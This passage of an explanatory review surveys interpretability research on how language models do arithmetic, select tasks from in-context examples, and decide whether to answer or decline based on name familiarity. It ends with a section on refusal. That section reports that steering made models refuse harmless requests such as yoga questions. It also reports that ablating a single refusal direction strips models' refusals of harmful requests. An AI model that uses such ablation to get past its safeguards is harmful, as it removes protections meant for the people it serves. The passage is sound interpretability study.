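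A sum can also be an intermediate step rather than the final answer. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the wrong answer, 9. Other features that represent the type of expression favor the circuits that use 9 as an intermediate step, and the model answers 27. The researchers suggest that this is a general strategy, in which one set of features does the basic calculations and another influences which circuits use the results. Of the evidence from arithmetic, this comes closest to supporting the gating account, though it is based on tracing one prompt.

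### Whether "bag" is the right word

Later studies agree that many neurons contribute to each answer, but several of them find more organization than the word "bag" suggests.

The rules may be organized by digit. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations distinguished between calculations in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units column of 347 + 231. They replaced the activations of one column's neurons with those from another sum. The model normally answers 578 for 347 + 231. When the units neurons' activations came from 261 + 512 = 773, it answered 573, so only the last digit changed.

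The replacement did not always work. In Llama3-8B, it produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama3-70B, it did so in only 7.5% of subtractions for the tens digit. On average, about 60% of the neurons in a Llama3-8B layer belonged to at least one digit's group, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%. Most of the neurons in a digit's group may therefore respond to the digit without contributing much to the answer.

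Digit groups could organize only some of the rules. A rule for results ending in 8 fits in the units group, but the rule for results between 150 and 180 depends on the hundreds and tens together, so it doesn't belong to the hundreds or tens group alone. Baeumel and colleagues also compared the top 100 neurons for addition and subtraction and found an overlap of 9 to 20%, depending on the digit. That is much lower than the 70% calculated above, but they ranked neurons by how well their activations separated different calculations, not by their effect on the answer.

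*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) challenges the word "bag" more directly. It argues that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers by a method like turning the hand of a clock. These models are the same as, or close relatives of, three of the models in the heuristics study.

A dial with *T* positions represents the number *a* as the angle 2π*a*/*T*. On a dial with ten positions, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Turning the hand nine places on from 6 brings it to 5, the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95. The same procedure on a dial with two positions shows that an even number plus an odd number is odd, and a dial with 100 positions gives the last two digits of the sum.

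Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number using circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a straight line that tracks its size. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so they call this a generalized helix. To test whether GPT-J uses it, they replaced the activation for the first number with a mathematically perfect helix. This raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they restored the real activation and 3.1 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms.

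In their account, attention heads bring the two helices to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J combine them into the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that into an answer. The middle step is the essential one, and they could not isolate it. They suppose that the model uses an identity such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

where *x* and *y* are the angles for the two numbers, but they did not find the neurons that multiply the terms. They also say that the clock method may be one of several that a model uses at once. The helix for the sum accounted for less of the behavior in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, and the helix was a worse description of the numbers in whole-number division and in multiplication by 1.5.

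Feucht and colleagues supply part of the missing step for Llama. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that write to the subspace containing the sum. Removing them cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP cut it only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for problems involving months, weekdays and hours were among the 28.

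The 28 neurons form groups, each with its own dial. The neurons in the ten-position group fire at intervals of ten, and their output vectors lie mostly in the plane of the ten-position dial. Each neuron pushes the dial's hand in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the two numbers in the prompt, and the combined pushes point the hand to the correct digit. The two-position group has two neurons. When Feucht and colleagues removed them, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbors, such as from 14 to 13 or 15.

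The same neuron can thus look like a heuristic or like part of an algorithm. Viewed alone, a neuron that fires when an even number and an odd number are added follows a simple rule about odd results, and it would count as a remainder rule in the heuristics study's classification. Viewed with the others in its layer, it is one component of a system for representing numbers. It is still fair to call the neurons "unordered" because their contributions add up, but at least these 28 are too closely connected to be called "unrelated".

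This doesn't settle the question for arithmetic as a whole. The 28 neurons are all in one layer and Feucht and colleagues tested them only on addition, whereas the heuristics study covered four operations and thousands of neurons in 16 layers. Responding to earlier work on such periodic features, Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that the features were only part of a larger mechanism. The dials also have limited control over the model. To change its answer, Feucht and colleagues had to reset the dials at ten times their natural size, and they suggest that the dials alone may not fully override later computation.

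Claude 3.5 Haiku's method partly fits both descriptions. Baeumel and colleagues summarize it as two pathways, one for the rough size of the result and one for its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway gives an estimate near 92 and the second gives a last digit of 5, which combine to give 95. The second pathway does the same job as a ten-position dial, but it looks more like a memorized table of one-digit sums. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, rather than the method found by tracing.

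### Rules outside arithmetic

Arithmetic might be unusual, because numbers have so many regular patterns for neurons to detect. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for similar groups elsewhere in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of ordinary text, recorded which neurons most affected each prediction, and grouped neurons that often affected the same predictions. A group passed their test on a prompt if removing it disrupted the prediction but removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers did not.

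They found thousands of groups of neurons. One group of eight does addition in ordinary sentences. Given a text that mentioned 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, the model predicted "three" as the next word. Without the eight neurons, it predicted "four". Other groups complete stock phrases, close parentheses or choose between "is" and "are".

Six neurons in six different layers make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them hardly changed the predictions, but removing all six changed them drastically. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", and the effects of the arithmetic rules add up in a similar way. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron disrupted the prediction.

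Small groups of neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. The search examined only the last token of each prompt and assigned each neuron to one group at a time, so it must have missed some groups. But the result is no reason to assume that most of what a language model does consists of small sets of simple rules.

OthelloGPT, a much smaller model, gives a clearer picture. It is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of random legal moves, with no board in its training data. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and 1,036 different board patterns can make a move legal in this way.

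*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reported 610 neurons that each detected a set of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons help work out what is on the board. For example, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a neuron that fires if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the mistake.

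The 2024 report could not rule out that the model also has a single compact algorithm. One reader replied that the distinction between many local rules and one algorithm may be less sharp than it seems. An ordinary program for finding legal moves would check one square after another in a loop. If a computer ran all the checks at once, as a transformer must, an observer would see only many local tests, even though a short program had generated them. The same objection applies to arithmetic. A short description could still cover all the local rules found there, and the dials in Llama are an example of such a description.

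OthelloGPT also combines local rules with a shared representation. A linear probe can decode the state of each square from the model's activations. If researchers edit the activations until the probe decodes a different board, the model predicts moves that are legal on the new board. The later rules therefore depend on a representation that many earlier rules helped build, and editing it affects all of them. But this representation describes the contents of 64 squares, so it gives the later rules their input rather than switching the model from one kind of behavior to another.

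## Choosing a task with one vector

Changing the operator in an arithmetic prompt changes which neurons matter, but the arithmetic studies did not establish whether one shared signal causes the change. Researchers test for such a signal more directly in task-selection experiments, where they move a single vector from one prompt to another and see which task the model then performs.

The experiments rely on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a model can continue with "light", although the prompt never mentions opposites. The weights don't change, so the activations must carry any information about the task that comes from the examples.

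### Moving a task between prompts

Two groups independently found in 2023 that a single vector could carry much of this information. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the following procedure:

1. Write a prompt with several example pairs, then an unrelated query word and an arrow.
2. Run the model and record the residual stream at the last arrow, at a layer near the middle of the network. This is the task vector.
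3. Write a new prompt that contains only a word and an arrow, such as "big →".
4. Run the model on the new prompt, but overwrite the activation at the arrow with the task vector at the same layer. The remaining layers run as usual.

They tried this on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Inserting the task vector preserved about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples, compared with 10 to 20% for prompts with neither examples nor vector.

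The vector could also override examples. Given examples of "give the next letter", LLaMA gave the next letter 92% of the time. When Hendel and colleagues kept those examples and inserted the vector for "make the letter uppercase", the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time.

The other group's paper, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023), looked for the attention heads that carry the task. The researchers shuffled the answers in the example pairs so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they selected the ten with the largest effect across tasks. These heads attend mainly to the answers in the example pairs. The sum of their average outputs for a task is its function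 vector. The researchers added this vector to the residual stream instead of overwriting the stream.

On prompts without examples, the function vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only the words that the model got right when it had ten examples. Adding the average of GPT-J's full residual stream, instead of the vector built from ten heads, gave an accuracy of only 9.5%. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x" means', GPT-J gave an antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it.

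### Selecting a computation or favoring certain words

A task vector can't contain the answers, because the same vector produces "small" for "big" and "slow" for "fast", and it comes from a run with a different query word. Overwriting the activation at the arrow also erases anything the earlier layers had gathered there about "big", so later layers have to use attention to gather it again. The rest of the network must therefore do the computation that depends on the query word.

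The gating account predicts this, but for some tasks the output-push account does too. Suppose that after "France →" the model gives a score of 6 to "is", 4 to "Paris" and 1 to "Tokyo". A vector that adds 3 to every capital city raises "Paris" to 7, the highest score. After "Japan →", the same vector gives "Tokyo" the highest score. The model already associates each country with its capital, so the vector only has to raise the scores of capitals in general.

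Antonyms are harder to produce this way. A push that acts only on the output changes the score of "cold" relative to "hot" by the same amount, δ, on every prompt. If the model without examples tends to repeat its input, "hot" might score 2 points above "cold" after "hot →" and 2 points below it after "cold →". To get both antonyms right, δ would have to be greater than 2 and less than −2, which is impossible. The vector therefore has to change what later layers compute.

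An experiment by Todd and colleagues shows this difference between tasks. They decoded each function vector into the words it favors, then built a new vector that favored the same top 100 words to the same degree. For capital cities, the new vector kept much of the effect, with an accuracy of 58% compared with 83% for the original, although the result varied widely between runs. It kept little of the effect for antonyms, where accuracy fell from 48% to 5%, or for capitalizing words, where it fell from 70% to 6%.

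The function vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers. If the vectors worked by favoring words directly, they should work at least as well near the output, where fewer layers could interfere. But the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length is relatively weaker in late layers, which may explain some of the drop.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied 12 tasks in six models using the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its earlier activations to show which words they already favor. In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering worked even though the correct answer hardly ever appeared among the top ten words at any intermediate layer of the unsteered run. An output push works only if the answer already ranks near the top, so these cases are evidence against it. The vectors decoded to incoherent lists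 of words, even those that steered with over 90% accuracy.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. A small neural network trained to read the activations found the answer in five of the ten cases. The scoring was also uneven, because a steered reply could count as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in its first few tokens, while the logit lens was scored only on the next token. And every prompt in Nadaf's study already named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector did not have to select the task on its own.

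*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives a cleaner case of selection, in small transformers trained from scratch to predict sequences from a fixed set of random processes. Each process was a separate task. The task vector came to represent how likely each process was, given the sequence so far. It did not directly encode the sequence's own statistics, which the model could have used to compute a prediction without identifying the process. Later layers must therefore supply the knowledge of how each process behaves, while the vector only identifies the process. These models were trained only to make such predictions, and a language model may not separate identifying a task from performing it as neatly.

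Gating better explains the results for antonyms and capitalization, while an output push might be enough to explain those for capital cities. This evidence doesn't include direct observations of the rules. Hendel and colleagues say that they don't explain how the model uses the vector, and their test with conflicting examples measured only the answers. When they inserted the uppercase vector, the "next letter" computation may have stopped, or it may have kept running without determining the answer.

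### How examples add up

If one vector selects the task, the model must build that vector from the examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that it does so largely by addition. They extracted a function vector for each example by restricting attention so that the last position could see only that example and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the full prompt's function vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Inserting the sum into prompts without examples recovered most of the effect of the full prompt's vector.

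Some examples count more than others. The pair "put → put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", while "go → went" fits only the past tense. Wang and colleagues mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples and measured how much attention each received. In one set of past-tense prompts with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the attention when the examples could not exchange information, and 61% when they could. Most of the resulting improvement in the vector came from this shift in attention, while changes in the content each example supplied contributed less.

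The control is thus itself a sum of many contributions, much like an arithmetic answer.

This vector also isn't active throughout the prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) took activations from different points in prompts of the form "Q: … A: …", using Google's Gemma 3 models. After a full example, a linear decoder could use the activations at almost any formatting token to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. But inserting activations from most of these tokens into a new prompt had almost no effect. Only those from the colon just before the answer reliably transferred the task.

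Information about the task can therefore be present without controlling anything at that point. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) raises a similar question about function vectors and a second kind, concept vectors, which come from other attention heads. Concept vectors might detect the task while function vectors carry it out, or concept vectors might only be a backup, which would be a case of several controls. The evidence so far doesn't decide between these possibilities, because the heads for both kinds of vector lie in similar layers and patching did not identify the concept heads as affecting ordinary example prompts.

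### Tasks that one vector can't carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like one example pair, condensed from all the pairs in the original prompt. Their theory uses a simplified transformer in which one pair, with input *x* and output *y*, leads to the prediction

*W* *q* = *y* (*x* · *q*)

for a new query *q*. Every prediction is then a multiple of *y*. A condensed example has the same limitation, because it replaces *x* and *y* with weighted sums of the inputs and outputs but is still only one pair.

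This restricts two-way tasks, such as "change the case of the letter", where "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". The mapping *W* must turn *x* into *y* and *y* back into *x*. If all predictions lie along one line, *x* and *y* both lie on it, so *y* = λ*x* for some number λ. Applying *W* twice multiplies *x* by λ² and must return *x*, so λ is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks that one example can support are therefore copying (*y* = *x*) and reversal (*y* = −*x*).

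Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on LLaMA 7B. The table gives accuracy with a task vector in each direction separately, then accuracy on the two-way task, once with ten examples and once with a vector.

| Task | Forward, vector | Backward, vector | Two-way, examples | Two-way, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
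| Present tense and gerund | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |

On the two-way letter task, the model often found the right letter but chose the wrong case. The exceptions were copying, at 98%, and antonyms, at 73% compared with 83% for examples. Antonyms would fit the theory if the model represents "happy" and "sad" as roughly opposite vectors.

The theory explains these failures better than it explains the successes. Taken literally, the formula would also rule out many one-way tasks, since "Paris" and "Tokyo" are not multiples of one vector, so real models must do something more. A task vector is not equivalent to an ordinary example either. On LLaMA 13B, a vector made from ten examples gave 85% accuracy on grammatical tasks, while one real example gave 56%. The failure on letters has a simpler explanation, because a vector that merely favored uppercase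 or lowercase would produce the same confusion, so an output push explains that failure at least as well as a gate does.

A similar doubt applies to a test on negation. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, used sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negating word, "not", and another was to identify its scope, the part of the sentence it negates, "call customer service often". They tested only sentences that the model had handled correctly with ten examples. Vectors restored 80 to 90% of the accuracy for the negating word, but 0 to 50% for its scope.

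The negating word was always "not", "no" or "n't", so a vector could do well by favoring those three tokens. The scope differs from sentence to sentence, so favoring certain words would help little. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest two other reasons for the failure on scope: the task of extracting a phrase of several words may be hard to convey in one vector, or the models may not have learned what scope is.

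Single vectors also work less well for counting and multi-part tasks. Li and colleagues asked models how many words in a short list were colors, or fruits. The models improved considerably with 32 examples, but vectors from those prompts recovered less than half of that accuracy. When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector from the colon supported only the first. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers, but did not fully restore performance on those tasks. A model can apparently replace one task selection with the next as it writes, so inserting a vector once may control only the start of the reply.

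### Training a vector to improve reasoning

So far the vectors have come from prompts with examples. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) instead trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, building on their 2025 work. The models attempted math problems, and training adjusted the vectors to make attempts with correct final answers more likely. The models' original weights stayed frozen. The table shows average scores on six math benchmarks.

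| Setup | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Vector at the last layer only | 29.4 | 14.7 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full training of all weights | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Vectors at every layer recovered about 97% of the gain from full training in Qwen and 96% in Llama. A single vector at the best layer recovered nearly 90%. Adding a constant to the activations can do almost as much as retraining billions of weights, so most of the mathematical ability must already have been in the base model.

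Random sampling explains part of the gain, though. The models drew each token at random according to its probability, which hurts long calculations. If the base models always take the most likely token instead, their scores rise to 24.8 and 21.5, which accounts for about a third of Qwen's gain and two-thirds of Llama's. When every Qwen model took the most likely token, the vectors recovered about 84% of the gain from full training.

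A vector added at the last layer can only push the output directly, because no later layer can respond to it. In Qwen, it mainly made replies more likely to begin with "To", and in Llama, with "Step". Sinii and colleagues got about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain in Qwen by appending "To" to each prompt and leaving the model unmodified.

A push toward one word can still change a whole reply, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A reply that starts with "To" may go on to set out a method, and the later calculations then depend on that beginning. The gating and output-push explanations lead to clearly different predictions for a one-word answer, but in a long reply an output push on the first word can also select which computations run afterwards.

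The vector added one layer earlier depends on the final layer's processing for much of its gain. When it was added after that layer's attention step, so that only the MLP could process it, it kept over half of its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. When it bypassed the MLP as well, it helped only about as much as the last-layer vector. The MLP's neurons therefore make the vector more useful than its direct effect on the output alone, although part of the result is still a preference for certain words, such as "calculations" over "solution". The vectors with the largest gains are nearer the middle of the network, where they are better placed to act as gates, but Sinii and colleagues have not yet traced how those vectors work.

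## Known and unknown names: switching between answering and declining

In the task-vector experiments, researchers inserted a vector and saw the answers change. That leaves open whether a model relies on such a vector when nobody intervenes. Researchers studying unfamiliar names started instead with ordinary runs. They found what looks like a switch that affects whether a chat model answers a factual question or declines for lack of information, and then tried to operate it.

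Models have to learn to decline. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, continued with "Pickleball". In ordinary text a sport usually follows such words, so a guess is the best prediction even for an unknown person. When asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, the model apologized and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

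### Two names, step by step

To find out what prevents the guess, Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the reply, a diagram that estimates how strongly each feature influences later features and the next token. The graph for Batkin contained these steps:

1. Features that respond to chat conversations in general activate a group of "can't answer" features. Every user's question has the chat format, so the "can't answer" features seem to be on by default.
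2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Meanwhile, features related to sports support naming some sport.
4. The "can't answer" features have more influence on the first token, and the model begins "I apologize".

The name "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to him. These activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features were all either inactive or weaker than in the Batkin run, and the model answered "Basketball".

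The "known answer" features can't be the source of the sport named in the answer, because several of them are also active when the question is about a computer scientist. The sport must come from something more specific, such as the features for Jordan himself. The gating account predicts that some features control whether the model answers and others supply the answer.

As with addition, Lindsey and colleagues traced a stand-in for Claude built from trained features. The stand-in reproduces Claude's activations imperfectly, so each graph is a hypothesis until interventions on Claude itself support it. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce another case from the same study, on how Claude plans rhymes, in open models. It reproduced the intervention's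 effect but did not find the features that had explained it in Claude, and it notes that the original study did not report steering strengths.

### The same signal in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs and asked each model for facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored every sparse autoencoder feature by how well it separated the two groups:

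*s* = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

To find "unknown" features, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for films could not rank first. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "known" feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the top "unknown" feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

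In a check on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B and the "known" feature on 6%. In Llama the figures were 76% and 13%. The features' correlation with word-by-word predictability was below 0.07 in all three models, so they don't simply measure how much easier familiar names are to predict.

Both groups then changed the signals and recorded the replies.

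| Model | Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Batkin | Raise "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a sport, such as chess |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan | Lower "known answer" | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan | Raise "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 unknown names | Raise "unknown" | Declines almost every time |
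| Gemma 2 2B | 100 unknown names | Raise "known" | Declines slightly less often |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 unknown names | Remove the "unknown" direction | Declines much less often |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 unknown names | Raise "known" | Declines no less often |

The forced-state account could explain some of these results. Lindsey and colleagues needed interventions large compared with the features' normal activity, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. In Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the activation. For one unknown player, Leo Barnhorst, the unsteered model gave Berlin as his birthplace. With moderate steering it declined to answer, with stronger steering it produced "a professional soccer player", and with the strongest its reply began with a fragment of a word.

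Ferrando and colleagues removed the "unknown" direction, which involves no such push. They adjusted the weights so that no component could write along it, and Gemma declined much less often. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it declines in ordinary operation.

The failures in the table are harder to explain with a single switch. Raising "known" worked in Claude but did little in Gemma and nothing in Llama, while raising "unknown" worked in Gemma but not in Claude. One direction did work both ways in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested that model on Polish names. Moving the activations one way along a familiarity direction at one layer raised the share of well-known names the model declined to describe from 24% to 100%, and moving them the other way lowered the share for unknown names from 73%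 to zero.

Even without steering, familiarity partly predicted when Gemma-4-12B would decline. The model declined to describe seven of 42 famous athletes, mostly those with low familiarity readings. Among obscure and invented athletes, the same readings hardly predicted which ones it declined to describe, but activations in later layers predicted this well. A later signal, with familiarity as only one of its inputs, therefore probably also affects whether the model declines.

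### What the signal does to recall

Ferrando and colleagues found that changing the signal affects factual recall as well as whether the model declines. In Gemma, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts about the person from there to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these later heads promote words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA".

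These heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction at the name reduced their attention even when the name was famous, and adding the "known" direction increased it. These additions were several times smaller than those used to make Gemma decline. Ferrando and colleagues compared the effects across all later heads with those of ten random features. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature raised attention significantly more than all ten, and the "unknown" feature lowered it significantly more than nine. In Gemma 2 9B, the top "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than only one of the ten, though the second-best did so for nine.

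This looks like a gate that controls how much information reaches the answer. But attention measures that only indirectly, since a head can still copy a fact while attending less to its source. A stronger test would be to probe later layers for "basketball" while the model declines a question about Jordan.

The Batkin graph looks more like an output push, because the features that favor naming a sport stay active but have less influence than those that favor the apology. But the model has no sport to recall for Batkin, so this case can't show what happens to a stored fact. The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed from the original run, so they could not have revealed an effect like the one in Gemma. A familiarity signal could both block recall and support an apology.

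### Hallucination as a misfiring switch

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model declined.

In the Karpathy run, several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, the "can't answer" features recovered and the model declined. Turning the "known" features up for Batson made the model invent an answer.

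Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such errors as misfires of the "known answer" circuit. Recognizing a name suppresses the model's default of declining, even though the model doesn't have the fact requested. It then produces a plausible answer, such as a well-known deep-learning paper when the question is about a deep-learning researcher.

The error is evidence that control and content are separate, because a model that declined whenever recall failed would have declined here. Recall failed, but the model answered anyway because its decision depended partly on recognizing the name. Alternatively, recall may have produced a strong candidate, since Karpathy's work is closely associated with ImageNet, and the "known answer" features may have responded to that candidate instead of the name. The interventions show that these features affect the reply,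 but not what activated them.

Evidence from Polish athletes favors the first reading, at least in showing that models recognize many names they know little about. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four models in the Polish Bielik family. In every model, a linear probe could distinguish famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet under a strict standard of five correct answers out of five, the smallest model met the standard for none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest met it for 19.

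The Bielik models also declined only twice in 2,520 answers, so a model can have a familiarity signal and still hardly ever decline. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base models, then used them to steer the chat versions. They therefore suggest that chat training connects declining to a signal that already exists.

If this is right, two models with equal knowledge could differ greatly in how often they invent answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), for example, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama declined the remaining questions, about 31%, while Gemma declined under 3%.

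Gemma 2B IT, an earlier chat model, also carries some information about whether an answer will be wrong. Among questions the model had answered, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature whose activation tended to differ before wrong and right answers. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, the feature would identify the wrong one about 73% of the time. The model had evidently not used this information to decline those questions.

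### Models that answer by default

Declining is not the default in every model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly and declined 147. All 147 concerned events after its training cutoff, and nearly every question about such events named a year. The model declined none of the obscure questions about earlier events and got about two-thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and declines mainly when something in the question suggests a recent date. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions that it did not answer correctly.

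Kazei then steered Qwen away from declining on 30 questions it had declined. At the strongest steering, 77% of the replies became wrong answers. The same steering on 30 questions Qwen had answered correctly left 93% of the answers correct. This suggests that Qwen had mostly declined questions it couldn't answer, and that suppressing declining did little harm to what it knew.

This result is only weak evidence that control and content are separate, because the design made damage to recall unlikely. Kazei added the vector after the last layer had processed the prompt. Recall for the first token was already complete by then, so the vector could affect the reply only by changing that token. Steering in the opposite direction made all 30 wrong answers open with words typical of a refusal, such as "As" in "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% of the full replies declined. Forcing the model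 to begin with such a word, without steering, had about the same effect. This direction therefore acts directly on the model's choice of first word, whatever mechanism in earlier layers normally leads Qwen to decline.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a different sequence from Claude's in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the highest logit of any token that begins an admission of ignorance from the highest logit of any other token, then calculated how much each attention head and MLP contributed to the difference. Support for answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model went on to decline. Components that favored declining acted mostly later and were often too weak to outweigh that support. On average, the models still leaned toward answering on 27% of unanswerable questions.

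The unanswerable questions that Nguyen and colleagues used had no definite answer or lacked a necessary passage, so the models may handle invented names differently. When they removed the components that favored answering, the models answered more often and became worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components therefore seem to carry information about whether a question has an answer, rather than simply pushing the model toward answering. The circuits typically included about 5% of a model's heads and MLPs, so any single signal that controls declining in these models is likely to be a sum of many contributions, as the function vector for a task is.

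## Refusal: one control, several directions

Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, even ones the models could answer. The best-known evidence that a single direction can control a model's behavior comes from Arditi and colleagues' experiments on refusal, which include the yoga example.

### The original finding

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at many points in the network, and kept the difference vector that worked best on separate prompts.

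They then added that vector while each model read 100 harmless instructions. The models normally answered such instructions, but with the vector added, they refused, as Gemma did when asked about yoga. Removing the direction greatly reduced the models' refusals of harmful requests.

In the yoga example, Gemma followed a stock apology with a warning that the poses can strain the body and that people should not try them without proper guidance. The vector was the same for all 100 instructions, so it can't have contained anything about yoga. Other parts of the model must have kept processing the request and supplied a reason that suited it.

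This division of labor fits the gating account, but pushing the output toward an opening such as "I am unable to" could have the same result, since a reason for refusing naturally follows those words.

Gemma's refusal described yoga as dangerous, so it is unclear what the vector represents. The harmful and harmless requests differed both in harmfulness and in whether the models refused them, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They also describe their result as an existence proof. Because they kept only the best of many candidates, they showed that each model has at least one effective direction, but not how many others it has.

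### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad and colleagues (2026) collected 11 kinds of prompts from four public datasets. Some involve harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others are requests that a model can't properly fulfill. Incomplete requests leave out necessary information, indeterminate ones have no definite answer, unsupported ones require abilities the model lacks, and "humanizing" ones treat the model as a person. For each kind, the researchers typically took 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 benign ones, and computed a difference in means.

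The resulting directions in Gemma 2 9B were clearly different. Their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, but the full range was much wider.

| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
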